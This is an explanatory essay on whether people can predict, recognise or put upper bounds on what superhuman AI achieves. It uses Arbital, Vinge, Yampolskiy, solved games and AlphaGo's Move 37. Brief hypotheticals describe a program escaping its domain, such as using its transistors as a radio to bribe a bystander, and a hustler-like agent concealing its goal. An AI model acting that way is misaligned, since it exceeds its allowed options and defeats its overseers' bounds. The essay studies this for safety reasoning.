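# Predicting the solutions of superhuman AI and bounding what it can achieve

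## What it means to predict, recognise and bound a solution

A computer system that is better than people at a task will often choose solutions that no one foresaw. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this situation in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI and mathematics. An agent is uncontainable in this sense "when we can't hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds", which is a separate matter from physically confining it. Arbital's writers then extended the idea to tasks whose rules people only partly know. In such tasks, people may fail to recognise that a solution works even while they are looking at it, and this may undermine their attempts to set an upper limit on what the system could achieve.

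A grandmaster cannot reliably predict a chess engine's next move (if she could, she would play as well as the engine does), and she may not see the point of the move once it is played. But she knows all the rules of chess, and with enough time she can play out the replies and see where they lead. She can also be certain that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, whatever move the engine finds.

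Yudkowsky gives the example of an 11th-century householder who wants to cool his house and is shown a sketch of an air conditioner. He understands the problem well and has decent ideas of his own, such as running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But the sketch is no use to him, because he doesn't know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

The two cases differ on four questions:

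1. Can people name the solution before the system produces it?
2. Can they tell that it will work when they see it, before anyone has tried it or explained it?
3. Can they tell once someone has also given them the facts they lacked?
4. Can they say what no solution will achieve?

The grandmaster fails the first question and sometimes the second. The third rarely arises for her, and she can answer the fourth with certainty for at least some outcomes. The householder fails the first two, might well pass the third after a few physics lessons, and should be very careful with the fourth. So a person can be unable to name solutions and still be right about what solutions cannot do. In what follows, "recognition in advance" means success at the second question, which is judging correctly that an untried plan will work.

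### Domains, strategies and the value of a plan

Arbital's *Real-world domain* defines a domain as a class of problems that someone can set a program to solve, with its own characteristic options. In Go the options are places to put a stone, and in driving they are steering, accelerating and braking. A domain also has rules, which determine what each option leads to. The rules of Go fit on a page, while the rules for cooling a house are the laws of nature plus the facts about the house, the weather and the neighbours. A strategy, or solution, is a plan or design that uses the available options to reach a goal. Searching means going through candidate strategies and comparing how well each would do.

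We can distinguish the four questions with some notation. Let S be the set of all strategies open to the system in a domain. For any strategy s in S, let v(s) be its real value, meaning how well it would do, in whatever unit suits the goal, such as the chance of winning or the number of degrees it cools a room. Let h(s) be the value people would assign to s if they saw it.

A theorem about S proves nothing about a system with options outside S, so it matters which options S includes. A robotic driver that can only steer and brake has a narrower set of strategies than one Arbital imagines, which starts a hedge fund and hires a human driver with the profits. The only domain wide enough to include that plan is the real world as a whole. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a chess match between two people in a room also offers options that the rule book doesn't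 list, such as bribery and distraction.

The quantity h(s) has to be the judgement that people would form from the plan alone. Suppose the householder knew that the sketch came from a workshop whose devices had never failed. He would then have an excellent reason to expect a cool house, even if he understood nothing of the machine. Reasoning from the makers' record is good reasoning, and it plays a large part in arguments about superhuman systems, but it is different from recognising the plan.

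It also matters which people we mean. A grandmaster can follow many of the moves a strong chess program might play that a novice could not imagine. For AI safety, the relevant people are usually the best-informed ones, with whatever tools they already have.

### Uncontainable and strongly uncontainable

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an overview of traits that could make an AI system dangerous, defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable within a domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search its options there, so it can do things they did not think of. The overview defines an agent as strongly uncontainable when people do not know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise the agent's solution even if told about it in advance.

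In the notation, an agent is uncontainable when the best s lies outside the part of S that people search. It is strongly uncontainable when h(s) stays low even after someone has put s in front of them. Here is a made-up version of the house, with values in degrees of cooling:

| Plan | Does the householder think of it? | h(s), his estimate on seeing it | v(s), the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| River water over the floor | yes | 4 | 4 |
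| A tall shaft that catches the wind | no | 6 | 6 |
| An air conditioner | no | 0 | 15 |

This householder has never seen a wind shaft, so he does not think of one, but he grasps the idea as soon as a traveller draws it. If the list stopped there, the traveller would be uncontainable for him in the plain sense, because only his search would have failed, and he could remedy that by searching harder or asking more travellers. Searching harder does not help with the third row. He could score every design in S, including the air conditioner, and still reject the best one because he scored it too low. This failure of scoring is what makes the traveller uncontainable in the strong sense.

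The first definition includes the word "effectively" because the definitions concern what people can do in the time they have. A reader who commented under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that anyone could in principle predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time.

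An agent can have either property in one domain and lack it in another. Yudkowsky's example is a chess program that plays a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily predict its behaviour in the wider world, because it will not reach out and upset the board. At noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), even a perfect player cannot surprise a person who knows the basic strategies, since that person also plays perfectly. A claim that a system is uncontainable must therefore specify a domain.

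A program can also be uncontainable without being better than people. Yudkowsky allows that a program could search a region of S that humans handle badly and still be the weaker player overall, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are cases of this. A surprising solution is therefore poor evidence by itself that the program that found it is superhuman. According to Arbital's overview, superhuman performance does strongly imply uncontainability in a rich domain, which is roughly one that is too large and irregular for people to search properly and whose known rules do not easily exclude outcomes.

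The two Arbital accounts of the strong form differ slightly. The overview emphasises rules that people do not know, while Yudkowsky's article emphasises facts that the agent knows and can use. The difference matters because human ignorance of a law of nature does not by itself give the system an advantage. The system may not have discovered the law either, or may have no option that exploits it. A claim that a system is strongly uncontainable therefore needs an argument that the system has the missing knowledge and can act on it.

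### Why an upper bound is harder to prove than a lower one

A lower bound on achievement is a claim that a system can do at least so much, and one working strategy proves it. Once somebody has switched on the air conditioner and read the thermometer, 15 degrees of cooling is possible, however odd the machine looks and however many other designs nobody has examined. (To prove it of a particular system, that system must also be able to find the design and carry it out.)

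A number b is an upper bound if v(s) ≤ b for all s in S. Finding a thousand strategies that fall short of b doesn't prove the bound, because a single strategy that exceeds b would refute it. If the householder claims that no plan will cool the house by more than 4 degrees because none of his plans does, his figure is only a limit on the plans he has thought of. If he adds the traveller's shaft and raises the figure to 6, he is still wrong, and he can't tell by how much.

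There are two ways to do better. If S is small, people can check all of it, which is how they know that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent opponent. If S is large, they can look for a property that every member shares. In chess, every bishop move is diagonal and squares on a diagonal have the same colour, so a light-squared bishop can never reach a dark square, however strong the player. Cognitive uncontainability therefore does not by itself rule out upper bounds, because people can sometimes prove that a system cannot do something without being able to foresee what it will do.

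The strong form does more damage, because if people are wrong about the rules, or about which options belong in S, a valid proof about all of S will give them a false bound. Yudkowsky attaches this warning even to noughts and crosses. The proof that the program can only draw holds so long as the program cannot, for instance, use its transistors as a radio, reach the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The example is far-fetched, presumably on purpose, but it shows that the proof covers only marks on a grid of nine squares, and not other ways the computer might affect its surroundings.

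According to Arbital's overview, strong uncontainability "may also imply" that people cannot readily put low upper bounds on a system's success. The dispute is over bounds tight enough to plan around. The householder could safely have said that no plan would cool his house by a thousand degrees, but that bound would not have helped him.

An upper bound on S applies to every system that has those options, but a particular system may stop far below it because it cannot find the best strategies. Arbital describes a problem whose good solution is like a single peak on a flat plain. No slope leads towards the peak, so an advanced agent may do no better than a person. An argument for an upper bound on what a particular system will achieve can therefore rest on the rules of the domain or on the weakness of the system's search, and each needs different evidence.

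### Whether an explanation would help

Arbital's definition of the strong form concerns a plan that people see without the background facts, so it does not address the third question. The householder in the story has the same kind of brain as the engineers who designed the machine, but lacks a few centuries of physics. A much bolder claim is that people could not understand some plans even after the fullest possible explanation, just as a chimpanzee could not understand an air conditioner. Arbital lists this as an open question, setting aside the trivial exception that people with enough paper could simulate, step by step, a mind that did understand.

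Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and novelist, believed the bolder claim. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, he imagined bringing Mark Twain into the 21st century by time machine. Twain would come up to speed in a day or two, but a goldfish never would. Vinge thought that people would be like the goldfish in relation to superhuman intelligence.

If people are in Twain's position, a system or a human expert could in principle supply the missing facts F, and the estimate h(s) would rise towards v(s) as people absorbed them. If they are in the goldfish's position, then for some strategies h(s) stays low for every F that a human mind can take in. People could still verify some solutions without understanding why they work, for example by running the machine and feeling the cold air, but that kind of test is possible only after somebody has built the machine.

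### Where the idea came from

Vinge met the problem as a writer of fiction. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it four years later. Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!* describes its hero as a chimpanzee with surgically raised intelligence and a wireless link in his brain. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with such an enhancement. He once tried something similar, but John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's recollection of the episode, in which he says a straightforward extrapolation of technology left him "precipitated over an abyss".

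Vinge says in Lightspeed that he first used the word "singularity" for this barrier on a conference panel in 1982. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded". Science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had been the first to run into this barrier, he wrote. He also separated weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would still not arrive at a human insight. Arbital uses "strong" differently. A mind that was only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense could do centuries of science in a short time and produce designs that nobody else would recognise, which would make it strongly uncontainable in Arbital's sense.

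Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote the Arbital articles between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The project stopped in 2017, and the LessWrong team later moved the public articles to the forum. They are wiki pages, some marked as unfinished, and offer definitions and arguments but very little data. They name Vingean uncertainty after Vinge but disagree with him on substance. The term means being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions while being more sure of the result it will reach, and the article that defines it rejects the idea that people can know nothing about a mind superior to their own.

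## Foreseeing the result without foreseeing the moves

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, a score that the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record. Its programmers could not have named its moves in advance. Arbital argues that anyone who builds a superhuman chess player has to give up that ability:

1. Suppose a programmer could name, in every position, the exact move Deep Blue was about to make.
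2. She could then sit down opposite Kasparov and play each move she had just named.
3. She would play as well as Deep Blue.
4. None of the programmers could play that well.
5. So none of them could name every move.

Arbital uses the name Vinge's Principle for the general form of this claim, that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. The programmers still knew that their machine's moves would push the game towards positions in which it won, because they had written the procedure by which it compared positions. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about the moves and confidence about the result.

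How confidently the programmers could predict a win depended on the opponent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only one point over six games, and before the match the programmers could be sure that it would play to win but not that it would play well enough to succeed. Against a club player, they could have been nearly certain that it would win.

### The uncertainty in numbers

Suppose a spectator watches Deep Blue play a club player. Assume the program has 20 legal moves on each turn, as it does on the first, although later positions usually offer more. She has no idea which move it will choose, so she gives each a 5 per cent chance. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Her uncertainty is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits per turn, or about 173 bits over 40 turns.

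She also gives Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of winning. If she counts a draw and a loss together as "no win", her uncertainty about the result is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A spectator who knew some chess could predict the moves better. If she narrowed each turn to four equally likely candidates, her total uncertainty about the moves would fall to 80 bits, still a thousand times her uncertainty about the result.

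The spectator's forecast of the moves is uninformative, but it isn't mistaken. Arbital points out that anyone who spreads probability evenly over the legal moves is guaranteed to be well calibrated, meaning that things she gives a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) proposed a score for this: take the forecaster's surprise at what happened, −log p, where p is the probability she gave it, and subtract the surprise she expected on average. A well-calibrated forecaster averages zero. The spectator scores exactly zero on every turn, knowing only which moves are legal, because each one surprises her by 4.32 bits, exactly as much as she expected.

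### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show what such a forecast leaves out. A second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the spectator's own probabilities for what Deep Blue would play in that position. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs in every position, yet she expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

Suppose, for example, that the spectator sees two moves worth considering. A quiet move gives a 60 per cent chance of winning. The other move sacrifices the queen, and she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it conceals a crushing attack. The sacrifice wins 95 per cent of the time if the attack is there and 20 per cent if it isn't. She believes that Deep Blue can see whether the attack is there and will play the sacrifice only if it is. RandomBlue will play it 5 per cent of the time either way. To isolate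 this one decision, assume that players of equal strength take over both sides afterwards.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she gives to the sacrifice | 5% | 5% |
| Her estimate of a win before the move | 62% | 58% |
| Her estimate after the quiet move | 60% | 60% |
| Her estimate after the sacrifice | 95% | 24% |

The sacrifice surprises her equally in both columns. When Deep Blue plays it, she concludes that the attack must be there, but when RandomBlue plays it, she concludes only that the random draw produced an unlikely move, and she relies on her own low opinion of that move (0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 20 ≈ 24).

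Arbital's general explanation is that if Deep Blue plays z, it ranked z above every other move, including x, the move the spectator thought best. x may have been worse than she believed, but z also had to beat all the remaining moves, so it is more likely that z is much better than it looked.

Before the move, her estimates for the two programs differ by less than four percentage points. The difference grows as the game goes on. If RandomBlue faced a choice like this on each of 40 turns, it would have about an 86 per cent chance of playing at least one sacrifice that did not work. The move-by-move forecast omits the link between which move the program plays and how good that move really is. The spectator can believe this link exists without being able to work out which moves are good.

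A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold both of the spectator's original beliefs, that each of 20 moves has a 5 per cent probability and that a win has a 99 per cent probability. It would follow every line to its end, see that most sequences of legal moves lose, and change one belief or the other. The spectator can hold both because she can't do this calculation, a limitation Arbital describes as a lack of logical omniscience.

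If she doesn't know which of the two programs is playing, the sacrifice doesn't help her work it out, because she gave it the same 5 per cent probability in both cases. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she still does, and her estimate of a win falls only from 60 to 59 per cent. This supports Yudkowsky's point that weaker programs can surprise people too. An odd move is a reason to expect success only for someone who already has grounds to think the player is strong. People who watched the Go program AlphaGo play its famous Move 37 had such grounds from its earlier results.

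### What a belief in skill predicts

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what, if anything, his belief in Kasparov's greater skill led him to expect. He was too weak at chess to tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. For either player, he could only guess the best move he could find himself, so he would have made the same forecast for both in any position. But his belief did lead him to expect that Kasparov would beat Mr. G. Someone who disagreed could bet against him on the match, even if they both made the same forecast for every move.

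A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that nobody can predict a single coin toss either, yet anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. A thousand tosses carry 1,000 bits of uncertainty, but there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 47 and 53 per cent of them will be heads. Since a coin is not intelligent, the commenter suggested dropping the unpredictable steps from the account as superfluous.

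The objection is right that a predictable total made of unpredictable steps is not by itself a sign of intelligence, but the RandomBlue test distinguishes Deep Blue from a coin. If the spectator swaps the coin for a device that draws heads or tails from her own forecast, her expectation for the total stays the same, because it follows from her forecast for each toss. If she swaps Deep Blue for a player that draws its moves from her forecast, she no longer expects that player to win. Deep Blue also adapts its play to setbacks, whereas a coin's next toss is still even after ten heads in a row.

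### Competence and goals

The spectator's 99 per cent estimate depends on Deep Blue being much better than its opponent and choosing its moves in order to win. If she is only 90 per cent sure that somebody has set the program to win, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they have set it to lose, her probability of a win falls to 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, because a strong program set to lose would almost always lose. Her uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to about 0.50, while her uncertainty about the moves stays at its maximum.

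Even if the program became perfect at whatever its owners had set it to do, her estimate would rise only to 90 per cent, and in the remaining 10 per cent of cases a loss would be more certain. Confidence about what a very capable agent will achieve therefore cannot be much higher than confidence about its goal, unless different goals happen to lead to the same result.

In an example from Arbital, people find a giant, well-designed alien machine whose purpose they don't know. They could still guess that its metal pipes are there to keep a shape and its superconducting cables to carry electricity efficiently, because a great many purposes require sturdy parts and energy. Observers may therefore be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. Arbital also suggests that if one short description covers the results of an agent's past actions, observers might infer that this result is the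 goal and expect the agent's future actions to lead to it too.

That inference is useful but can easily be wrong, because a record can fit more than one goal. A pool hustler loses several low-stakes games so that his opponent will raise the stakes. The opponent sums up the results as "this man loses at pool" and bets on it. He has mistaken the hustler's different goal for a lack of skill, and nothing in the early games would have corrected him.

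Deep Blue's programmers did not have to rely on its record. They could reason from how it searched the tree of possible games to the abstract conclusion that it would play to win. Arbital calls reasoning of this sort Vingean reflection when the system being judged closely resembles the one doing the judging, as when a program considers whether to rewrite itself. Tiling agents theory, which studies agents that build successors like themselves, gives the idea a logical form. The designer does not try to prove "the successor will do a₁, then a₂". It tries to prove a general statement:

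for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a serves the goal.

Such a statement covers actions that nobody has listed, and it has the same "for every" form as an upper bound on achievement. A simpler example is that if a chess program only picks from a list of legal moves, every move it makes will be legal. The programmers can know this without knowing what the move will be.

### Yampolskiy's proof

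In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the copying argument into an impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any person.

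The argument is sound, or close to it, for a person who works unaided and predicts every decision, but those two conditions limit it a good deal.

The theorem shows only that a forecaster must fail to predict at least one decision, so one who missed a single decision in a million would satisfy it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and chess shows how much better. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, describes a model that uses a player's rating and a computer's evaluation of each available move to estimate the probability that the player will choose that move. Regan uses these probabilities to project how often the player will agree with the computer. His main principle is that agreement means little when one move clearly stands out and much more when many are nearly equal. For example, when a player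 must recapture a piece or lose the game, a novice can also name the engine's move. Even a high success rate may be of little practical help, because someone who predicted 39 of an engine's 40 moves and played her own choice for the other could lose the game on that move.

The proof also doesn't rule out prediction with a copy. An observer who runs the same program on the same inputs can learn its decisions before the original makes them. This doesn't make her as smart as the system, because the copy computes the decisions. Running such a copy is easy in chess, but in the wider world she would need to give it the same information as the original, and quickly enough to use the answer. Yampolskiy cites undecidability results to the effect that some programs' behaviour cannot be known without running them, but these are separate from the copying argument and need their own premises.

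The argument that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system also assumes that the system's advantage comes from its choices, when it might come from speed. Any clerk who knows the rule could predict the decisions of a trading program that buys a share whenever it is cheaper on one exchange than on another, but the program outperforms every clerk because it acts within a fraction of a second. The argument applies where people could carry out the same choices if they knew what to choose.

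Where people already know the best play, a system has no better choices to make, so the contradiction never arises. Even then, they may be unable to predict its move. A perfect player of noughts and crosses might open in any corner, and a person who plays just as well can be sure that it won't lose without knowing which corner it will take. So being unable to predict a player's moves does not show that the player is superior. Yampolskiy suggests, as a heuristic, that surprise should be proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predicted agent and the predictor. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since its moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's but it plays badly.

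None of this refutes Yampolskiy's claim, which is only that exact and consistent prediction is impossible. But he gives "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for unpredictability, and the proof concerns only whether people can name a system's choices. It doesn't directly address whether they would recognise a good choice on seeing it, or how much the system can achieve. He also concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible for ever. That would follow if safety required somebody to foresee each action, but a guarantee can sometimes cover all the actions at once, as with the legal moves. The proof does not settle whether anyone can give such a guarantee for a powerful system outside a game.

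His own survey of the literature gives reason for moderate hope about coarse predictions. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The exact state of some automata can't be computed without running every step. Yet they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata by using simpler ones that ignored the small details.

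### Is the future after superhuman AI unknowable?

Vinge's original claim was broader than one about chess moves. In his 1993 essay, he described "an opaque wall across the future" and said that what lay beyond it was unknowable. Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson organized a critical discussion of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list in September 1998.

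The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable in Vinge's sense. He argued that this was a very strong claim because it ruled out any knowledge of the world after superhuman AI. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome, since they could not foresee the results of any present action. Bostrom then offered some predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. A superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. The people who built the first superintelligences could influence the systems' values, and those values would determine what the world became. He thought there might be only a few plausible values, each leading towards a world that contained as much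 as possible of whatever that value favoured.

These forecasts have the same structure as the forecast that Deep Blue will win and rest on the same assumptions. The forecast of a wave of colonisation assumes that more matter and energy would help the agent achieve its goal, which is true of many goals but not all. The prediction based on the builders' values fails if the builders make a mistake and the system ends up with other values, a possibility Bostrom himself raised. He also noted that someone could know which value would win and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would maximise it.

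Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and found it "ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions" about a world with superhuman AI. He accepted that predictions might be much less reliable than before, but thought people could at least rule things out. For instance, special relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal could be sent into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no technology will provide one. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen's approach does not depend on a superhuman system's goals or competence, because physical laws apply to every agent. However, these laws still leave a great deal that such a system could do. In a later essay, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen identified the raw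 power that superintelligence will confer as its fundamental danger.

Hal Finney gave a different reply (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People often say that superhuman minds will be to humans as humans are to insects, so Finney asked what an insect can predict about people. A butterfly has something like a model of the world built into its behaviour, in which humans are large animals to avoid. This model works reasonably well, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time with models no richer. By analogy, people might correctly predict some simple things about superhuman agents while missing nearly everything else.

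Finney's argument shows that partial prediction is possible despite an enormous gap in intelligence. It is less reassuring about whether the less intelligent side can bound what the other can do. The butterfly's rule covers a hand with a net but not insecticide, so a butterfly that relied on that rule to judge the worst humans could do would be badly wrong.

Vinge conceded part of the case. He remarked that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind, while this group mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still favoured the stronger version by intuition but admitted that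 he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to find plausible a more level-headed picture in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, said Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the milder phrase was hard to object to. About a week later, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. In another message, which Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge explained why he expected more than another familiar technological horizon. He wrote that human minds had been flexible enough to cope with past changes, but that this one would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

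Vinge conceded more clearly on what superhuman systems could achieve. He recalled once suggesting that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He now agreed that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are unattainable. But he did not accept every limit that the other commentators took for granted. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had written that superhuman minds would still have to contend with the tough laws of the universe. Vinge answered that there might be problems no one had guessed, and that some supposedly immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

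## Games whose rules are fully known

Vinge's worry about misconceived barriers does not apply to games such as chess and Go, because people invented the rules and wrote them all down. A player who stays within the game cannot discover a new rule, though people may lack the time to work out the consequences of the existing ones. Games therefore show how well people who have all the relevant facts can bound what a player can achieve when they cannot foresee its moves.

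### Proving that no strategy wins

To find the best possible result in noughts and crosses, we can give every position a value V from the point of view of the player who moves first. A finished game is worth +1 if she has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if she has lost. For an unfinished position p, we look at all the positions one move away:

- if it is her turn, V(p) is the highest of their values;
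- if it is her opponent's turn, V(p) is the lowest.

Tic-tac-toe has only 765 positions, according to the journalist Kenneth Chang, so the calculation, working backward, soon reaches the empty board, whose value is 0, a draw.

A player does not need all these values to be safe. She needs one defence t such that

for every strategy s, s does no better than draw against t.

This is an upper bound on what her opponent can achieve, and she proves it with a single strategy of her own. A working strategy usually proves only a lower bound on what its player can achieve, but when one player's gain is the other's loss, that is also an upper bound for the opponent. She has to check the strategy against every possible sequence of replies, which people can do by hand in noughts and crosses.

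Checkers (draughts) has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) reports that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. The paper also gives an explicit strategy that never loses, with either colour and against any opponent.

A proof that White can hold a draw must deal with every move Black might make, but it needs only one good answer to each, so it doesn't have to examine every position. If each player had 8 choices on each of 10 turns, there would be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, lines of play. A proof for one side would have to follow only 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

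In checkers, Black moves first and has seven possible moves. The proof needed the exact value of only one of them. After that move, White has a reply that leads to a proven draw, so Black cannot count on more than a draw. The researchers then showed that White's other six replies also leave Black with at least a draw, so the move is worth exactly a draw. For each of Black's other six first moves, they had to show only that White can prevent a Black win. Some of those moves might lose, but the game would still be a draw, because Black can choose the move that draws.

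The search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, fewer than one in a million of those that exist. The resulting proof is still far too long for a person to check. Schaeffer told Chang that it was a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". Schaeffer and colleagues had other researchers independently verify some of the computations. They also compared the main lines with published human analysis and found errors only in the human analysis. Confidence in the bound therefore depends partly on trusting the software and the machines.

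Even a superhuman checkers player that nobody has built yet can do no better than draw against someone who follows the proof's drawing strategy, but it can still beat people who play without it. The stored part of the proof contains about ten million positions, and a computer has to search for roughly two minutes to continue a line beyond it, so no one could follow the strategy from memory. Marion Tinsley, whom the researchers call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and he narrowly beat their program Chinook in 1992. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any person.

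Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Nobody has proved what the result of a perfectly played game would be.

### Correct moves without reasons

The checkers proof relies on databases that give the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion positions in all. The researchers built them backwards from the end of the game, a technique called retrograde analysis:

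1. List every position with a given number of pieces, starting with the smallest, and label those in which the game is already over.
2. Label a position a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Label it a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat until no more labels can be added. The positions left over are draws, because neither side can force a win.

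Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which the computer has already labelled. Chess programmers use the same method to build endgame tablebases, which cover positions with only a few pieces left. A tablebase gives an exact upper bound for each position. If it lists a position as a draw, no player of any strength can beat an opponent who consults the table.

The programmer can also record how many moves each win takes. If the winning side is to move, this number is one more than the smallest number among the positions its winning moves lead to. If the losing side is to move, it is one more than the largest number among the positions it can move to. The checkers databases omit these numbers to save space, so they label a position as won without showing how to make progress. A player who picked at random among the winning moves could move her kings back and forth forever without winning.

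Some of these wins are extremely long. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a ten-piece checkers position in which a forced win takes 279 moves, counting both sides, and they expected harder positions to need more. The winner has to make 140 correct moves, and the early ones may bring no advantage that a person can see. The table contains no explanation for any of them except that every reply loses. An expert who trusts the table can look up a move and be certain it is right without recognising that herself.

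### Move 37

Go is too large for a complete table, so players have to judge unfamiliar moves by experience. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, explains that players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line.

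Silver recalls that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, was watching in the company's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was explaining the moves. The colleague stopped, taken aback, and tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen this one. For the next hour or two, the group was unsure what AlphaGo's plan was.

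These people knew every rule of Go and could see the whole board, but they still could not tell whether the shoulder hit on the fifth line was good. They had relied on a convention that summarises what has worked for earlier players, whereas the rules allow a stone on the fifth line. Anyone who had treated the convention as an upper bound would have wrongly concluded that no such move could be worth playing.

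AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the move with helping it to win. One victory is weak evidence that the move was good, since a strong player can win despite a poor move. Professionals' adoption of the idea is better evidence. Silver says that they now regard such a move as reasonable and study the corner sequences of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it found the standard human sequences and then replaced some of them with sequences that people did not know. Silver helped to build both programs and is hardly a neutral judge, but a study of human Go decisions by Shin and colleagues (2023) is consistent with his account. According to Dharna and colleagues, it found that people's play had improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players broke away from traditional strategies. Better play does not by itself show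 that players understand the new moves, since they may have memorised them.

Experts can also dismiss a good plan because it resembles a bad one. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by betting far more than was in the pot. Its developer Noam Brown says good players had long ignored this tactic because they associated it with bad players. At the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held. The professionals still lost, and such large bets later became much more popular in high-stakes games.

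Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, accepts that a strategy used by the program Diplodocus works, but he still won't use it. Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, by building fleets and leaving its border with France weak. The plan worked partly because its opponents didn't recognise it. Most of the people playing France thought a naval Germany was no threat to them, so they didn't attack. Zijlstra suspects that he could raise his average result by copying the opening, but he hates the risk of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

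### Teaching grandmasters

Experts who miss the point of a machine's move might be able to learn it from a teacher. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these lists, and they looked for directions associated with AlphaZero's plans. For each concept, they chose the v that satisfied the constraints defining the concept and had the smallest sum of absolute values |v₁| + |v₂| + …. Minimizing this sum keeps the description short by making many of v's entries zero. On simple concepts that people had already labelled, such as the presence of a particular piece, the method often needed only about ten examples.

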